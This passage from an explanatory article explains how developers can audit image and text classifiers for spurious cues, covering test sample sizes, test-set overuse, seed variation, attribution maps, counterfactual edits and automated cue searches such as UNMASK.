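2. Measure the gap for each cue in both models, on the same test pictures. Without the earlier measurement, the developer can't tell a replacement cue from one that the model used all along. Some tests need a control for accidental success, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. If nobody can edit the cue, the developer can compare the pictures that a rule based on it gets right with those it gets wrong, as the X-ray study did for hospitals.
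3. Vary the cues jointly. Some test pictures should have several misleading cues at once, because the UrbanCars classifiers lost far more accuracy there than the separate gaps suggested.
4. Test on labelled pictures from a source that played no part in training or in choosing the model.
5. Repeat the training with different random starting values and compare the gaps across runs.

### How many test pictures the audit needs

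A cell is a set of test pictures with the same combination of cue values. Suppose accuracy is *p*₁ in one cell and *p*₂ in another. The number of pictures each cell needs is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test finds a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. *n* is about 680 for a fall from 90% to 85% and about 2,500 for a fall from 90% to 87.5%.

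Three cues with two values each make 8 cells, and ten cues make 1,024. Filling every cell quickly becomes impractical, but a developer can settle for less:

| Cues | What needs 680 pictures | Total pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every combination of all three | 5,440 |
| 10 | Every combination of all ten | 696,320 |
| 10 | Every combination of any two | 2,720 |
| 10 | Each value of each cue | 1,360 |

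The total for pairs is so small because each picture counts towards all 45 pairs of cues at once. This works only if the developer can assign the cue values evenly, usually by editing or generating pictures. Testing pairs can also miss a failure that occurs only when many cues take particular values together. If the model failed completely on one combination of values for all ten cues, that combination would make up only 1 in 256 of the pictures with any matching pair of values, and accuracy for the pair would fall by less than half a percentage point.

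Editing each picture to show both values of a cue further reduces the number of pictures needed, because differences between pictures no longer add noise. If changing the cue turns the model's answer from right to wrong on 7% of pictures and from wrong to right on 2%, about 280 pictures are enough to detect the five-point fall in accuracy. Comparing two models' gaps takes more data than measuring one gap. If the old model has no gap and the new one has a five-point gap, the developer would need about 1,250 pictures per cell with separate test pictures for each model, though usually fewer if both are tested on the same pictures.

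Testing many cues also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lowering the level to 0.5% per test reduces this to about 5%, but raises the number of pictures needed from 680 to about 1,160.

Real validation sets are often far too small. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender imitated a medical project with little data. Most of their validation sets had 200 pictures, with only two in each rare group. Accuracy in such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right 60% of the time would get a perfect score in 36% of cases. Some correction methods seemed to work better with inaccurate cue labels than with accurate ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute mainly to these tiny groups.

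### Choosing models on the test set

A test also loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose they train 20 versions that are all 85% accurate and test each on 680 pictures. If the versions make independent errors, the best one would score about 87.6% by chance.

The damage can be much greater when the test reverses a known correlation. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, studied VQA-CP, a set of questions about pictures. Its creators rearranged an existing dataset so that common answers to a given type of question in training are rare in the test. For example, if most training questions that begin "Is there a" are answered "yes", most such test questions might be answered "no". A model that ignored this pattern would have to use the picture to answer.

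But a model can also do well by learning the pattern and reversing it. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the picture, looks only at the first few words of the question and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, while the best published method in their comparison got 73%. On yes-or-no questions held back from the training data, it scored only 55%.

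VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most of the published methods were tuned on the test set. To show the effect, the researchers tried a more ordinary method, which trains a network to avoid the right answer when a question is paired with a random picture. When they set the strength of this training to get the best overall test score, that score rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, above all the published methods. Nearly all of the improvement was on yes-or-no and counting questions. Accuracy on open questions, which are hard to guess, rose only from 44.0% to 44.2%, and overall accuracy on questions held back from training fell by more than ten points.

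Developers usually checked for such losses by retraining their model on the original dataset. This hid the problem, because the answers in that dataset are more balanced, so a model has less of a pattern to reverse. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both kinds of data. In an audit, this means including pictures where the cue agrees with the label and pictures where it doesn't. A model that has learned to reverse the cue will do better on the pictures where the cue and label disagree.

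They also recommend testing with several kinds of cue and several strengths of correlation, since a method built around one known pattern may not work on others.

### Models that differ only by chance

Two models can have the same score on ordinary test data and still rely on different cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, may affect which of these models a developer gets.

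Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On pixelated pictures, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test therefore barely reflected how much the networks differed on pixelated pictures. Pixelation isn't a spurious cue, but the researchers found the same problem in language models, whose reliance on gender cues varied from run to run.

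The gap can vary between training runs, so comparing one run on the old dataset with one on the new can show a wider gap that the new data did not cause. If the gap varied as much as accuracy on pixelated pictures did, a developer would need roughly five runs on each dataset to detect a five-point change in the average gap, and roughly 24 to detect a two-point change. More test pictures would not reduce this variation, because it comes from training.

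The average over runs describes the training data and procedure rather than the particular model that goes into use, so the developer should measure that model's gaps separately.

### Attribution maps

The audit can test only the cues on the list. To find others, developers often use attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to the model's answer. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag, the map should highlight the tag.

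Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as using the cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10% switched. They then compared each model's maps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The table shows this similarity, where 1 means identical, for tagged pictures and the simplest of the four mapping methods.

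| Task | Model that uses the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so a developer who relied on them would often suspect a sound model. The maps also did not reliably reveal the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

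A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one. On such pictures, three of the four methods produced maps for models that used the tag and models that didn't with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. By their own scale, though, these scores mostly mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But a developer rarely has a second model, known to be free of the shortcut, for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues.

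A study of 200 people supports the pessimistic view. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a model with a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested, so people became more doubtful but didn't reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious cues, the median fell to 2 for explanations that test named concepts but stayed at 3 for attribution maps.

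*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) removes small patches of a picture one at a time and checks whether the patches that matter most lie outside a box around the object. The check can be automated for all of ImageNet, but it would miss a cue on the object itself, such as its colour.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the cue in the training data instead. It tests this by planting a red patch in a task with sheep and cows. When the network mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow, an ordinary map of the pixels that mattered in that picture could not show what was missing. Tracing the mistake to the most influential training picture, and then to the pixels that mattered in it, revealed the patch. A slight difference in blur or lighting would be much harder for a person to spot than a red patch, which immediately looks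 out of place.

### Clusters and disagreements

Looking at maps one by one is slow, and the cue may be absent from most pictures. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) automates part of the search by grouping pictures with similar maps. Ideally, one group contains the pictures that the model classifies by the intended feature and another contains those it classifies by the cue. A person then looks at a few pictures from each group.

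Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on nine versions of five image datasets, most of them with planted or artificially strengthened correlations. It produced usable cue labels for five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of a hair-colour task where the cue was gender, which involves many features of a face. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and the researchers doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could repeat them. SpRAy may also find nothing if the model uses the cue in the same way on every picture, because all the pictures would fall into one group.

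Another approach is to train two models on the same labelled pictures and penalise them for agreeing on a second, unlabelled set. If the labelled cows are all on grass but the second set includes cows on sand, one model may learn to use the grass and the other the cow's shape. The pictures they disagree on then suggest what the two cues are. But if the cows in the second set are also all on grass, the penalty won't push the models to separate these cues. The models could also learn two different unintended cues, such as grass and a watermark, with neither using the shape.

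Networks also often disagree without any such penalty. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and on 51% of pictures in ObjectNet, a harder set of object photographs. A developer would therefore have to sort through many disagreements that probably have little to do with any single cue.

### Edits that change the model's answer

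An image generator can also search for cues by changing a picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. Delzer and Bender show this with a smile classifier and a planted watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. In one case, the generator left an unsmiling mouth unchanged but made the watermark bolder, and the classifier's answer changed to "smiling".

A person can look at each edited picture and judge whether the right answer has really changed. Feedback accuracy is the share of edits for which it has. Measuring it doesn't require a list of cues, so a developer could compare it before and after retraining to look for an unexpected replacement cue.

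Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation adds the misleading edits to the training data with their correct labels. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, this method had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions. In the version where the watermark was most closely linked to smiling, average group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. But in one version of a tumour-detection task with slides from two hospitals, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

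These results probably overstate how well the method works somewhat, because a network trained on balanced data replaced the human judge and Bender is one of the method's inventors. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also reports that the method beats the alternatives on five datasets without prior knowledge of the cues. The method still can't reveal a cue that its generator is unable to draw.

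*UNBOX* (2026) needs even less access to the classifier, using only its output probabilities. It repeatedly rewrites the prompt for an image generator until the classifier is very confident about the resulting pictures. The words in the final prompt and the contents of the pictures then suggest cues the classifier may be using. The published examples show that the method can find such cues, but they don't show how many it misses.

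### An automated search in text

The most complete recent procedure is for text. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". It writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false, so a computer can check the whole dataset. The procedure then has three stages:

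1. It keeps patterns that are linked to a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
2. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but points to the wrong label, and tests whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and the procedure measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in the label that the pattern suggests.

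On natural language inference, the search found the known cues of word overlap and negation. The edits showed that the classifier BERT used 9 of the 10 patterns from the search, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, used 6. Neither classifier relied on one pattern that raised the odds of a label tenfold. A correlation in the data therefore shows only that a model might use a cue, and a developer has to test each model separately.

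People had already labelled mentions of eight identity groups in a dataset of online comments, which allowed a rough check of what the search misses. The patterns covered six of these groups but not "male" or "female".

In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 left the right answer unchanged. But an edit that removes a negation word may also change the sentence's length or tone, and the procedure often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of the pattern alone. The search also can't find cues that are hard to express as a simple program, such as topic or style.

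Ravuru and Srivastava applied the search to comparisons used to evaluate reward models. In one part of the data, it tested 95 candidates and found nothing. They point out that this part may contain no surface cues, or only cues that such programs can't describe.

### Reading the model's internal features

Developers can also examine the network's internal features. One method, which Adebayo and colleagues tested, finds the direction in those features that separates pictures with a chosen concept, such as a hospital tag, from pictures without it. It then measures how much moving in that direction changes the score for a class.

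When researchers planted cues, this method detected the tag and the stripes if they tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than attribution maps, but it missed the blurred background. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the results didn't differ significantly between a model that used the tag and one that didn't. The method can therefore confirm that a model uses a visible cue researchers already suspect, but it doesn't identify cues they haven't thought to test.

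*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to find spurious cues that nobody has suspected yet. It maps the concepts inside a vision transformer and the links between them, then looks for concepts that contribute to a class but seldom appear with it in a reference dataset. In a network trained on ImageNet, this method found candidate cues for freight cars and hummingbirds. However, if the reference pictures contain the same spurious correlation as the training data, the cue will often appear with the class and seem legitimate. The reference data must therefore be more varied than the training data with respect to the cue, which is hard to ensure when the cue is unknown.

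### What a clean result means

If the audit finds no significant gap, the developer can say that, for this model and these test data, no listed cue or tested combination had a gap above the size the test could detect. Because the power is 80%, the audit would still miss a real gap of exactly that size one time in five. If ten cues each had such a gap, it would miss two on average.

Reporting a range for each gap is more informative. If accuracy is 90% in each of two cells of 680 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3.2 to 3.2 points, so the result is still consistent with a gap of three points.

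Searching for unlisted cues can add to the list, but finding none doesn't mean the list is complete. A model that shows no gaps may still be using a cue that no one varied instead of the intended feature.

The result also may not apply to a new source. Checking this with unlabelled pictures, which are easy to collect, requires assumptions about how the new source differs, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The same unlabelled pictures can be consistent with different correct labels, and therefore with different accuracies.

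Their own method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. It uses labelled data from the original source to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of pictures above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on that data. The share of new pictures above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy at the new source. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a wide range of datasets. But a classifier that relies on grass may be just as confident about a camel on grass as about a cow, so the method could easily miss a shortcut that fails at the new source. To check for such a failure, the developer has to label some of the new pictures and measure the gaps again.
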